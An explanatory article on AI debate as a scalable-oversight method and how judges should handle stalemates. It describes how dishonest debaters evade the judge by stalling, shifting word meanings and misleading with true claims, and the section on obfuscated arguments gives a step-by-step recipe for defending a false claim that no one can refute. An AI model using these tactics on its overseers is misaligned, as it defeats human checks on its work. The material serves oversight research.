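# How to judge an AI debate that neither side wins

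## How AI debates are judged and what counts as a stalemate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, who knows less than either of them and decides which one wins. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. A debate is a stalemate if it ends, or could continue indefinitely, without giving the judge enough reason to accept or reject the claim being debated. Whoever writes the rules has to decide in advance what happens in a stalemate.

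### The 2018 proposal

People can teach an AI system a task by demonstrating it, and when they can't demonstrate it, they can often still grade the result. Someone who could not steer a robot through a backflip can see whether it landed one. Grading stops working when the flaws are too subtle for the grader to notice. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed adding a second AI system, rewarded for pointing out flaws, and letting the first one answer.

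In an AI debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither can benefit by helping the other mislead the judge.

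Debate depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, lying makes it easy for the opponent to win, so training should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

A weak judge might cope, because the debaters can narrow the dispute. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion. The judge cannot count them. But the debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and the rest must lie in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half, the opponent again picks the false part, and after thirty splits a single number remains. The judge tests whether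 that number is prime and awards the win accordingly. The judge only has to do some addition and one test, because the debaters follow a single path through an argument far too large to read.

Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The setting made honesty easier because neither debater could lie about a pixel.

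Language models arguing in words have given more mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates on programming problems and logic puzzles with five pairings of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge. Debate made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers, so the judge had little to gain from the debate.

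### A code change as an example

Suppose an AI coding agent submits an 8,000-line change to a company's billing program. It claims that the change is safe to merge into the working version, meaning that no customer will be charged wrongly as a result. This agent is the proposer, the debater who makes and defends a claim. A second AI, the critic, argues that the claim is wrong. The judge is an engineer who can follow any short passage of the code but doesn't have time to read all of it.

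The engineer's position is common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for the company's own coding tool, and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

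A good debate about the billing change might start with the critic's claim that a customer who presses the payment button twice will pay twice. The proposer answers that the new code locks the account while a payment is in progress. The critic replies that the code releases the lock before it records the payment, and gives the line number. The engineer reads a dozen lines of code and sees which side is right.

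### Two uses for a verdict

A verdict can serve as a training reward. The developer runs many debates, rewards the winner of each, and adjusts the model to make winning behaviour more frequent. A single verdict has little effect, but a consistent bias matters because the model learns to exploit it. Irving and colleagues intended debate to be used this way, and they say the trained model can afterwards answer questions without debating.

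The other use is to decide whether to act on one claim, as when the engineer reads the debate to decide whether to merge the change. Here a single wrong verdict can be enough to cause all the harm. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that one transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side argued competently and raised the relevant criticisms. Training is supposed to make debaters competent, so the second use depends on the first.

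Some proposals use debate both during and after training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes that two models keep debating each new problem after training, without a human judge, and that the first model's output be trusted unless the second points out a flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research agent that is trained on debate verdicts and works in a sealed data centre. When the agent produces a research paper, the developer runs several more debates on it and uses the paper only if it is judged true in all of them.

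After a stalemate, the engineer can leave the change unmerged for a day and ask a colleague. But a training run with thousands of debates needs a numerical score for each one, and experts can review very few of them.

### What the judge believes and what the judge rules

After the debate, the engineer may think it 55% likely that the change is safe. That belief can take any value between 0 and 100%, but the verdict must be either to accept the claim or to reject it. To turn the belief into a verdict, the engineer needs a standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before the judge may accept it. With a belief of 55%, the engineer merges the change if the standard is 50% and rejects it if the standard is 95%.

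In a zero-sum debate, the judge must give a ruling however weak their belief is, because the payoffs must sum to the same total after every possible debate. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) makes this explicit in a mathematical model. Before the debate, the judge publishes a rule that gives each side's probability of winning for every possible pair of arguments, including the case where both debaters do nothing. The two probabilities must always sum to 1. The judge may toss a coin or lean to one side, but cannot leave any case without probabilities, because the game would then be undefined.

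Debate designers choose how much the reward reflects the judge's uncertainty. In the digit experiment, the debater whose digit the classifier scored higher won, however small the margin. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems against a critic and polled a weaker judge model eight times on each debate. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and an even split would give each 0.5. The vote share captures some of the judge's uncertainty, but it can differ from the judge's confidence. A judge that is 55% sure and always votes for the likelier side will vote the same way all eight times.

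Irving and colleagues also considered graded payoffs, in which the judge gives one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other receives the negative of that score. They worried that under all-or-nothing payoffs, a debater who expects to lose has reason to gamble, perhaps by looking for a subtle argument but perhaps by misleading the judge. The drawback of graded payoffs is that the judge must make a finer judgement than which side won.

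An engineer deciding on a real change also faces this problem, because the change stays out of the program while the engineer hesitates, which amounts to a temporary rejection. The judge can refer the case, which means declining to decide and passing it to a check that takes more work. But referral postpones the question, and if the debaters are still in training, someone must also decide what reward they get for a referred debate. The rules of a debate should therefore contain a default verdict, an outcome fixed in advance for debates that end in stalemate.

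### Two kinds of error

A judge can make a false acceptance, such as merging the billing change when it overcharges customers, or a false rejection, such as turning it down when it is harmless. The two errors seldom do equal harm, and a protocol (a set of debate rules) can reduce one without changing the other. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairings where debate helped, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points but hardly changed the rate at which they rejected right answers.

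The corresponding properties of a protocol are soundness, which means false claims do not win under it, and completeness, which means true claims can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify both. Completeness *c* means that when the claim is true, an honest proposer gets it accepted with probability at least *c*, whatever the critic does. Soundness *s* means that when the claim is false, an honest critic keeps the probability of acceptance at or below *s*, whatever the proposer does. They require *c* to be above one half and *s* below it. With *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, the judge rejects at most a tenth of true claims and accepts at most a fifth of false ones, provided the honest debater plays as the protocol prescribes.

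Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two numbers. If a true claim wins two debates in three, it wins the majority of three independent debates about 74% of the time, and more repetitions bring that closer to 100%. This corrects only errors that vary from one debate to the next, so it doesn't help when a judge falls for the same trick every time.

Soundness and completeness are not very useful alone. An engineer who rejects every change follows a perfectly sound protocol but never ships anything. The rule that Buhl and colleagues suggest for research papers also favors rejection, though less severely. If a true paper has a 95% chance of surviving each of ten independent debates, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. The default verdict for stalemates involves the same tradeoff, since rejecting by default wrongly rejects every true claim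 whose debate stalls, while accepting by default wrongly accepts every false one.

### Three ways to get stuck

Stalemates come in three kinds. In a repetition, the debaters keep repeating the same points. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flawed step. In a residual disagreement, the judge understands both cases, but the evidence leaves the claim too uncertain to accept or reject.

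A long debate can still be making progress, since fifty rounds of review may have turned up fifty separate faults. Irving and colleagues suggested checking this directly by asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, the debate has not converged.

Agreement between the debaters does not show that they have settled anything. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had a reviewer model and a critic model discuss proposed code changes until they agreed, for at most five rounds. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. Under a rule that checks only whether the debaters still disagree, that debate would have counted as resolved.

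### Why the 2018 guarantee left no room for stalemates

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They showed that such a debate, if both sides play perfectly, gives the right answer to any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory (formally, an amount that grows no faster than some power of the question's length), however long the computation takes. As far as anyone knows, a fast judge working alone can answer far fewer questions.

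In the simplest debate, each side makes one statement. If there is some statement *x* for which the judge finds in the proposer's favour whatever the critic replies, the proposer can force a win by saying *x*. Otherwise, the critic has a winning reply to anything the proposer says. With more turns, one side can still force a win on every question. The number of turns is fixed, and the judge's last step is a mechanical check with a yes-or-no result.

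The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other, the critic, picks out one step as wrong. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step the critic chose and three give that step's result and two inputs.

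Finding the winning statement can mean searching through more possibilities than any real machine could examine. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the error. A computer can count the primes up to 2³⁰ but not up to 2³⁰⁰, so an opponent who is sure that the total is wrong may not know which half to name. Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power removes this difficulty, and so rules out stalemates.

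Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. When a question was too hard to settle within the length of a debate, they wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and concluded in *Debate update* that the earlier hopes had been too optimistic. In their view, when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recovered part of the guarantee in 2023 with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Their result requires the debaters to be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could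 check.

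## Recognising repetition, shifting meanings and missing evidence

A judge can often tell from the transcript why a debate has stalled, and several kinds of stalemate have an easy repair that is worth trying before the default verdict. Most of these repairs come from experiments at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, in which people played the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the 2019 work. The debaters argued about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but in free-form debates even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

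### Reopening the same question

A debate has become repetitive when the judge could delete the last few statements and lose nothing. This happened often in the free-form debates, where both sides kept rewording the most compelling part of their case. Evasion was a common cause. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would still hold if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then added a new question to take control of the discussion.

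Barnes and colleagues responded by structuring the debate. Each debater supports its answer with a few short claims and objects to the other side's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the subject of the next round, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge doesn't have to keep track of every unanswered question.

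But someone has to choose which disputed claim comes next, and this gives a dishonest debater a new way to stall. Barnes and Christiano found that if a randomly picked debater makes each choice, the dishonest debater can return the debate to the same question whenever it has control. Suppose the honest debater needs five choices in a row to reach a line that the judge can check, and every choice by the dishonest debater sends the debate back to the start. If a fair coin decides who chooses, the debate lasts 62 rounds on average, or 2,046 if the honest debater needs ten choices in a row. The delay helps a debater who would lose once the debate reached a line the judge could check. Barnes and Christiano proposed penalising debaters for choosing to continue.

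A milder remedy is to tell the debaters to add at least one new argument, example or other consideration. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, hold eight-turn debates on 71 motions in six languages. Lai scored each turn by measuring how similar each of its arguments was to the closest earlier argument in the same debate, then averaging the results. The instruction lowered the similarity score in all six languages.

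Lai's score is too crude to use for deciding when to end a debate. It correlated only weakly with people's labels of which arguments were repetitions (a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement). One reason is that a rebuttal can have nearly the same content as the argument it answers. The score was more informative across whole debates, since more repetitive debates tended to get lower marks from a separate AI judge. Lai recommends using it to monitor debates, not as a stopping rule.

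Repetition is weak evidence of dishonesty, because cooperating models also repeat themselves. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three AI agents work together on a task for seven turns. Eight human experts examined 170 discussions in which the agents' answers had got worse, and found a lack of progress in 35% and a lack of clarity in 25%. Adding a fourth agent, which gave the others feedback when the discussion drifted, reduced the number of drifting discussions by 31%. So a repetitive debate can be worth continuing if the judge first demands new material or names the question that still needs an answer.

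### Words that change meaning

The structured debates limited each argument to 250 characters, and short claims are often ambiguous. A dishonest debater can exploit this by using a phrase with two meanings. On one meaning the claim is true but doesn't support the conclusion, and on the other it would support the conclusion but is false. The judge can spot this when the phrase seems to change meaning depending on which objection the debater is answering.

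In the billing debate, the proposer might say that a second press of the button cannot charge the customer again because the account stays locked while a payment is in progress. If "in progress" means until the bank approves the payment, the account does stay locked, but a second press just after approval can still cause a second charge. If it means until the program records the payment, the lock would prevent a second charge, but the code releases it too early. The proposer can use the first meaning when the critic points to the early release, and the second when the critic says that a lock that ends at approval is too short, so each reply seems reasonable to the engineer.

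The critic can ask what the phrase means, but by then the proposer can pick the definition that helps its case. Cross-examination removes this advantage. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of the debate after that statement. If the debater is a language model, the copy can be the same model shown the transcript only up to that point. The opponent does this outside the main debate and quotes any useful answers to the judge.

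Here the critic would ask the saved copy of the proposer whether a payment is still in progress after the bank approves it but before the program records it. If the copy says yes, the critic cites the line that releases the lock too early. If it says no, the critic argues that the lock doesn't prevent a second charge. The rules let the critic ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge any contradiction between the answers. If the copy refuses to answer, the critic can quote the refusal to stop the proposer relying on the claim later. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would defeat evasion, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed.

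In the idealised setting where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. But debaters may be hard to train with cross-examination. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues thought that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might never settle. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute was a teammate who left the room and later answered after reading the debate only up to the disputed statement.

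Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. The billing debaters may agree about everything the code does and still disagree about whether a double charge counts as "charged wrongly" if the program refunds it within the hour. Cross-examining a debater won't help, since neither debater has the authority to say what the question means. Barnes and Christiano gave this job to a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge. The definer could read similar problems to learn which simplifications were usual, but saw neither the debate nor the correct answer. For the billing change, the definer could be a manager who knows what the company promises its customers. If the manager doesn't see the debate, the definition is less likely to favour one side.

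### True claims that mislead

A debater can also mislead the judge with claims that are all true. Suppose the proposer says that the program passes every existing test, that the change doesn't alter the price calculation, and that the new lock works on every type of account. The engineer may conclude that the change is safe, although none of the tests involves pressing the button twice. The warning sign is that the critic concedes or quibbles with each claim but still rejects the conclusion. In a structured debate, the critic has to choose one claim to dispute, even though none of these claims is false.

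To solve this, Barnes and Christiano added another question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The critic can now accept all three claims but dispute the answer to this question. The next round is about whether passing the existing tests shows that a second press is safe.

Asking which answer is better also avoids some arguments about whether a statement is true. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Similarly, the engineer only needs to decide whether "merge it" is a better answer than "don't merge it yet", not whether "the change is safe" is strictly true.

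A misleading case is harder to answer when it also sets the terms of the discussion. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims within that breakdown. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the breakdown than when they presented their own case. The 2019 rules therefore had both sides present their own arguments at the same time before either could object. If a critic has only raised objections, the judge can ask it for its own account, such as what the code does when a customer presses the button twice.

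### Arguments that attack each other

Debates can stall even when the debaters use words consistently and answer each other directly. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a way to work out when a set of arguments settles a dispute. Dung ignores the arguments' content and records only which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable relative to a set *S* if, for each of its attackers, some argument in *S* attacks that attacker. *F*(*S*) is the set of all arguments acceptable relative to *S*. For any finite set of arguments, applying *F* repeatedly from the empty set ∅ until nothing changes produces the grounded extension, which contains the arguments that even a very cautious judge should accept.

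Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe the same procedure with labels:

1. Label an argument "in" if it has no attackers or if all its attackers are "out".
2. Label an argument "out" if an argument that is "in" attacks it.
3. Repeat until no more labels can be added, then label the remaining arguments "undecided".

Consider two arguments about the billing change:

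- **A (proposer):** According to a comment in the code, the lock lasts until the program records the payment, so a second press cannot charge the customer again.
- **B (critic):** According to the design document, the lock ends when the bank approves the payment, so a second press can charge the customer again.

The conclusions contradict each other, so A attacks B and B attacks A. Each argument has an attacker that is not out, so the procedure cannot start. In Dung's notation, *F*(∅) = ∅, and both arguments stay undecided. Restating A doesn't help, because B attacks the new version too.

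Now the critic adds argument C: line 212 of the code releases the lock before the program records the payment, so the comment is wrong. C attacks A, and nothing attacks C. This gives *F*(∅) = {C} and then *F*({C}) = {B, C}, after which nothing changes, so the critic's side wins. The proposer would have won in the same way with an unattacked argument against B.

The proposer may have an answer to C. Argument D is that the program never runs line 212. It removes C from the dispute and leaves A and B where they started:

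| Arguments made so far | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | undecided | undecided | | |
| A, B and C | out | in | in | |
| A, B, C and D | undecided | undecided | out | in |

More debate can therefore settle a mutual attack, but only if it produces an argument that the other side cannot answer. Dung summed up the principle with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", but a debater who speaks last ends with an unattacked argument even if the opponent could have answered it. The judge should therefore count an argument as unattacked only if the opponent had a fair chance to reply. Even then the argument may be false, because the labels depend on the debaters finding the right objections, and neither debater can find them when the argument is obfuscated.

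Three arguments can also attack each other in a circle. Suppose the debaters rely on three records of a trial run. The test report shows that the payment log is missing entries. The payment log shows that the monitoring tool was faulty. The monitoring tool's output shows that the tests crashed, which makes the test report worthless. Each record discredits the next, so all three are undecided.

A circle of three attacks is worse for the judge than a mutual attack. With A and B alone, the judge could consistently accept either one and reject the other. The circle allows no consistent position of this kind. If the judge trusts the test report, they must reject the payment log. Nothing then counts against the monitoring tool, which discredits the test report.

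With only two debaters, however, one of them must rely on at least two of the three records, and any two of the three conflict. The judge can ask that debater which one to withdraw. If it withdraws the payment log, nothing attacks the monitoring tool, so the tool is accepted and the test report is rejected. This works for any circle with an odd number of arguments, because two neighbouring arguments must belong to the same debater.

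### Debaters who barely disagree

Some debates stall because there is little to argue about. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that two debaters free to choose their positions often proposed essentially the same answer. They then agreed, if the rules let them, or argued about superficial or irrelevant details. A zero-sum reward encourages such arguments, because one side has to win even when the answers match.

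Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern among cooperating agents, which often proposed small changes of wording when working on summaries, paraphrases and translations. Answers got worse at some point in 76–89% of discussions of these tasks, compared with 7–21% for tasks with more objective answers.

To detect this kind of stalemate, the judge can ask each debater what should happen differently if it wins. If both would have the engineer merge the same code, the dispute doesn't matter to the decision. More debate between them is unlikely to help, but the shared answer could still be wrong, especially if both debaters are copies of one model. The remaining time is better spent treating the shared answer as a single claim and assigning one debater to attack it. Wells and colleagues found it easier to get meaningful disagreement from this arrangement of one proposer and one critic.

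### Thin evidence and disputes about values

The engineer may understand both arguments and still not know which is right. For example, the double charge might happen only if an old version of the company's phone app sends each payment request twice, and nobody has checked whether it does. Both debaters agree that this fact would decide the matter. More debate can identify the missing fact but can't supply it, so the engineer needs to run the old app against a test copy of the program and see what it sends.

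Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with a puzzle about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain why. The experimenters dropped the puzzle because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only support was an observation it couldn't explain. In a later discussion of the 2020 results, the researchers said that debate probably suits knowledge gained from step-by-step reasoning better than knowledge gained from patterns in data. An AI that has seen thousands of billing programs may be right that this one looks dangerous, yet be unable to give the engineer a reason.

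When evidence is thin, debaters should be able to say how uncertain they are, but rewarding only the winner discourages this. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks more accurate whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

They proposed scoring the probabilities instead, with a rule under which a debater does best on average by stating its real belief. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on its rival when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over many such claims, it falls behind by an average of about 0.09 points per claim. This makes the debaters' stated uncertainty more believable, but the engineer still has to decide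 what to do about a 98% chance.

Debaters with complete evidence can still disagree about values. Suppose the program could hold the lock until it has recorded each payment, but this would make every payment two seconds slower and some customers would give up. Both debaters accept the estimates of lost sales and prevented double charges, but they disagree about how many lost sales are worth accepting to prevent one double charge.

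In Dung's terms this is a mutual attack, and accepting either side is consistent. A decision about priorities can settle it, but no further fact about the code will. If company policy is that no customer may ever be charged twice, the policy counts as an argument against the faster version, and the proposer has no authority to overrule it. The question-definer can supply the policy during the debate, although it is better to include it in the question from the start. If the company has no such policy, the engineer should refer the choice to someone with the authority to set one.

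## Recognising an argument that neither side can check

Demanding a definition or new material helps when at least one debater knows what is wrong with the other side's case. When an argument is obfuscated, neither debater knows what is wrong with it, even if both know that its conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either.

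Suppose the proposer defends the billing change with a thousand short claims, each about a small piece of the code. The critic has seen many billing programs and is confident that this one will overcharge somebody, but it can't find the false claim. The engineer reads fifty of the claims and they all look correct.

### The physics debates

Researchers at OpenAI met the problem in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for a wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. One pipe seemed to have a higher pressure by this principle, so its water should go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find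 the mistake. Under the rules Barnes and her colleagues were using, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

The judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that preference, because the judge would have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments, which is hard in a subject the judge doesn't understand.

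In 2020, Barnes and Christiano studied the problem more closely. The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. The first judges, recruited through an online platform, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team therefore gave candidates a short test of attention and critical reasoning, and a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate questions. It accepted people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but would still find the debate questions hard.

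As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They drew three of these arguments as trees, for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each answer in a tree depends on the answers to the subquestions below it, down to claims simple enough for the judge to decide. Nothing at the early splits showed which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to look at every question in the tree.

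The honest arguments were also large. Two of their trees already had about 30 nodes each when less than half filled in. A third, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. It also had a weak node where the honest debater would probably have lost and needed to go back and reorganise the argument.

In the two 30-node trees, the debaters barely disagreed about any single leaf. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To rule for the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. For example, under the logarithmic scoring rule, if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater has the better expected score only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely.

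Small doubts also add up. If each of an argument's 30 steps is 96% likely to be true, given that the earlier steps are true, the chance that all 30 are true is only 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without strongly disputing any part of it.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
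2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance that, if it is false, assuming it would help you support your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
6. Defend each of these new claims in the same way.

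For the billing change, the proposer might choose the subclaim that the program never handles two payments from one account at the same time. The proposer must then defend both this subclaim and the claim that the change is safe if the subclaim is true. If the change is unsafe, at least one of the two is false, but the proposer doesn't need to know which. After many repetitions, the proposer either is defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, which make it easy to argue for a false conclusion.

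The method is easiest to verify in formal logic. "P ⇒ Q" means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, because A ⇒ F is false if A is true and true if A is false.

The debater then picks two more even-chance statements, B to defend A and C to defend A ⇒ F. This gives four leaves:

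- **1.1:** B ⇒ A
- **1.2:** (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- **2.1:** C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- **2.2:** (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The four leaves together imply F, so at least one must be false. In fact exactly one is:

| A | B | C | The false leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | true | either | 1.1 |
| false | false | either | 1.2 |
| true | either | true | 2.1 |
| true | either | false | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of leaves, but exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, and a critic that can't work out whether the chosen statements are true can do no better than guess which leaf is false.

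Barnes and colleagues had already found a similar trick with numbers. Suppose both debaters know the total count over a huge range, but can count exactly only in small intervals and must estimate in larger ones. The dishonest debater adds a little to the true total, estimates the count in each half, and spreads the discrepancy evenly between the halves, repeating this at each split. If there are far more small intervals than errors to hide, its figure for the interval the judge finally checks is probably right.

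### Factoring RSA-2048

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano ask whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard.

The honest debater reports that a test for primes shows RSA-2048 is composite, meaning not prime. It proves that the test is reliable by showing first that a certain lemma is true, and then that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

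The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The second claim should stop at the square root of RSA-2048, a limit that Barnes and Christiano leave out. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor below its square root, so with this limit exactly one of the two claims is false.

The honest debater knows this but can't tell which claim is false. If it always could, it could keep narrowing the range until it found the factor. Instead, it has to guess which half to challenge at each split, and it takes about a thousand splits to reduce the range to a single number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the dishonest debater uses a strategy that takes little computation but forces its opponent to solve an intractable problem.

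The dishonest debater can copy the honest debater's objection by saying that one of the two steps in the proof about the test must be wrong, although it doesn't know which. As the debaters expand their arguments, both debates reach a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one.

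Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof about a test for primes is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is a reason to trust it, whereas nobody would expect to find a factor even if one exists. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the proof wouldn't be very long, so a mistake would be far easier to find than the factors. The two kinds of argument are harder to tell apart in practical cases, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

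### What the judge sees

In two hypothetical debates, the proposer makes an argument with a thousand steps that all have to be true. In the first, one step is false, and an honest critic says the argument contains a mistake that it can't find. In the second, every step is true, and a dishonest critic says the same thing. Both proposers reply that a mistake is too unlikely to matter. A step the judge checks at random will be correct 999 times out of 1,000 in the first debate and every time in the second.

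An honest critic that knows one of two claims is false, but not which, can still state its doubt precisely. It should give the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. Giving each claim 50% without that condition would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. However, a dishonest critic can also give the 50% and 0% estimates.

An honest proposer could escape this problem by showing that the critic should have been able to find any mistake. According to Barnes and Christiano, this can fail because the claim may be untrue, the proposer may not know whether it is true, or the proposer may know it only from experience that it can't convey to the judge.

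When the critic can't locate a flaw, a judge who always accepts the conclusion gets the first debate wrong, and one who always rejects it gets the second wrong. Anthropic proposed in 2023 that debates could go undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case, which would spare the judge from guessing.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose the judge thinks it 50% likely that a thousand-step argument is bad, and a bad argument would contain exactly one false step. The judge checks 50 steps, choosing each at random from the full thousand, so the same one can come up twice, and finds nothing wrong. A bad argument passes this test with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, and a sound one always passes. The probability that the argument is bad therefore falls only slightly, from 50% to 0.951 / (0.951 + 1), or about 48.7%.

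If a bad argument would contain 100 false steps, it would pass with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The same 50 clean checks then lower the probability that the argument is bad from 50% to about 0.5%. In general, if the initial probability is *p* and a fraction *f* of the steps in a bad argument are false, the probability after *m* clean checks is:

*p*(1 − *f*)^*m* / [*p*(1 − *f*)^*m* + 1 − *p*]

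Starting from 50%, this gives the following probabilities that a thousand-step argument is bad:

| False steps in a bad argument | After 10 clean checks | After 50 | After 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.7% | 48.7% | 37.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 0.5% | almost 0% |

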